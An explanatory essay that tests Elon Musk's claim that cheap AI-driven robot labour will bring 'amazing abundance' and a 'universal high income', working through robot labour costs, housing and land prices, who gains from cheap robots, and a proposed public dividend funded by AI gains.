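Musk uses "amazing abundance" to mean that AI and robots will produce so much that almost everyone can have the goods and services they want. He opened the December meeting with the slogan "Accelerate Amazing Abundance", according to Cailian Press. In 2025 he had said that robots could end poverty and work as surgeons, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*. People would live on what he calls a "universal high income". A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone that covers their basic needs, but Musk told shareholders to expect a high income instead, "where anyone can really have almost anything they want".

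The argument starts with the claim that robot labour will be very cheap. By Todd's method, a $20,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 76 cents an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles this, and electricity adds 3 cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects that to fall by about two-thirds each year. Robot labour could then cost less than a tenth as much as human labour in rich countries.

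The next step in the argument is that cheap labour makes goods cheap, which is only partly true of housing. Vernon estimates that construction is about 60 per cent of the price of a new home, and that labour is half of that. If labour costs fell by 80 per cent, the house would be about a quarter cheaper. Robots in mines, sawmills and trucks would make the materials cheaper too. Holz's robots could copy Manhattan's buildings, but they would not make more land, and Manhattan is expensive largely because people pay to live near particular jobs, friends and parks.

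A supporter of Musk could answer that land is expensive because good cities are rare, and robots that build cities in months would make good ones common. That seems right for most people, who want a pleasant home in a lively place and don't mind which one. But building more cities wouldn't help with things people value because others can't have them, such as the best view in the city.

The last step, from cheap goods to high incomes, is the weakest. Someone who loses a job to a robot needs another source of money to buy even a cheap house. Musk's examples in December were a taxi driver who manages a fleet of driverless cars and a builder who leads a team of Optimus robots. Both are jobs, so they don't explain how the income would be universal. They are also hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that AI and robots would "run out of things to do for humans".

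Owning a robot might not solve the problem. If robots are cheap and plentiful, their owners will compete until an hour of robot work costs little more than the electricity and repairs. A builder who owns ten robots would then earn very little from them, because everyone else could hire ten just as cheaply. Most of the gain would go to consumers through lower prices, and the rest to people who own whatever is still scarce, such as land, minerals, chip factories and patents. If a few companies instead keep control of the robots and charge high prices, they will earn a great deal, but goods won't be as cheap. Musk expects Optimus to bring in about 80 per cent of Tesla's revenue in the long run.

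There would probably be enough for everyone. If ten billion robots each produced as much as an American manual worker earns, they would add $400 trillion a year at today's prices, which is $50,000 for every person alive and more than three times what the world economy now produces. Falling prices would also make redistribution cheaper. If they fell by 90 per cent, a payment of $5,000 would buy what $50,000 buys now. A government could then provide a high income with a fairly modest tax on robots or their owners, though many poor countries might have neither to tax.

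Musk's plan does not specify who would make these payments. Feng Ji, the Chinese producer of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, proposed a mechanism in an essay published six days before Tesla's meeting. Wages would remain the main source of income, but everyone would also receive an equal public dividend, funded from the extra wealth that AI creates by replacing workers. According to Cailian Press, he sees the dividend as a right because everyone has inherited the civilisation that made AI possible. It would be hard to collect because someone would have to decide how much of a company's profit came from replacing workers.
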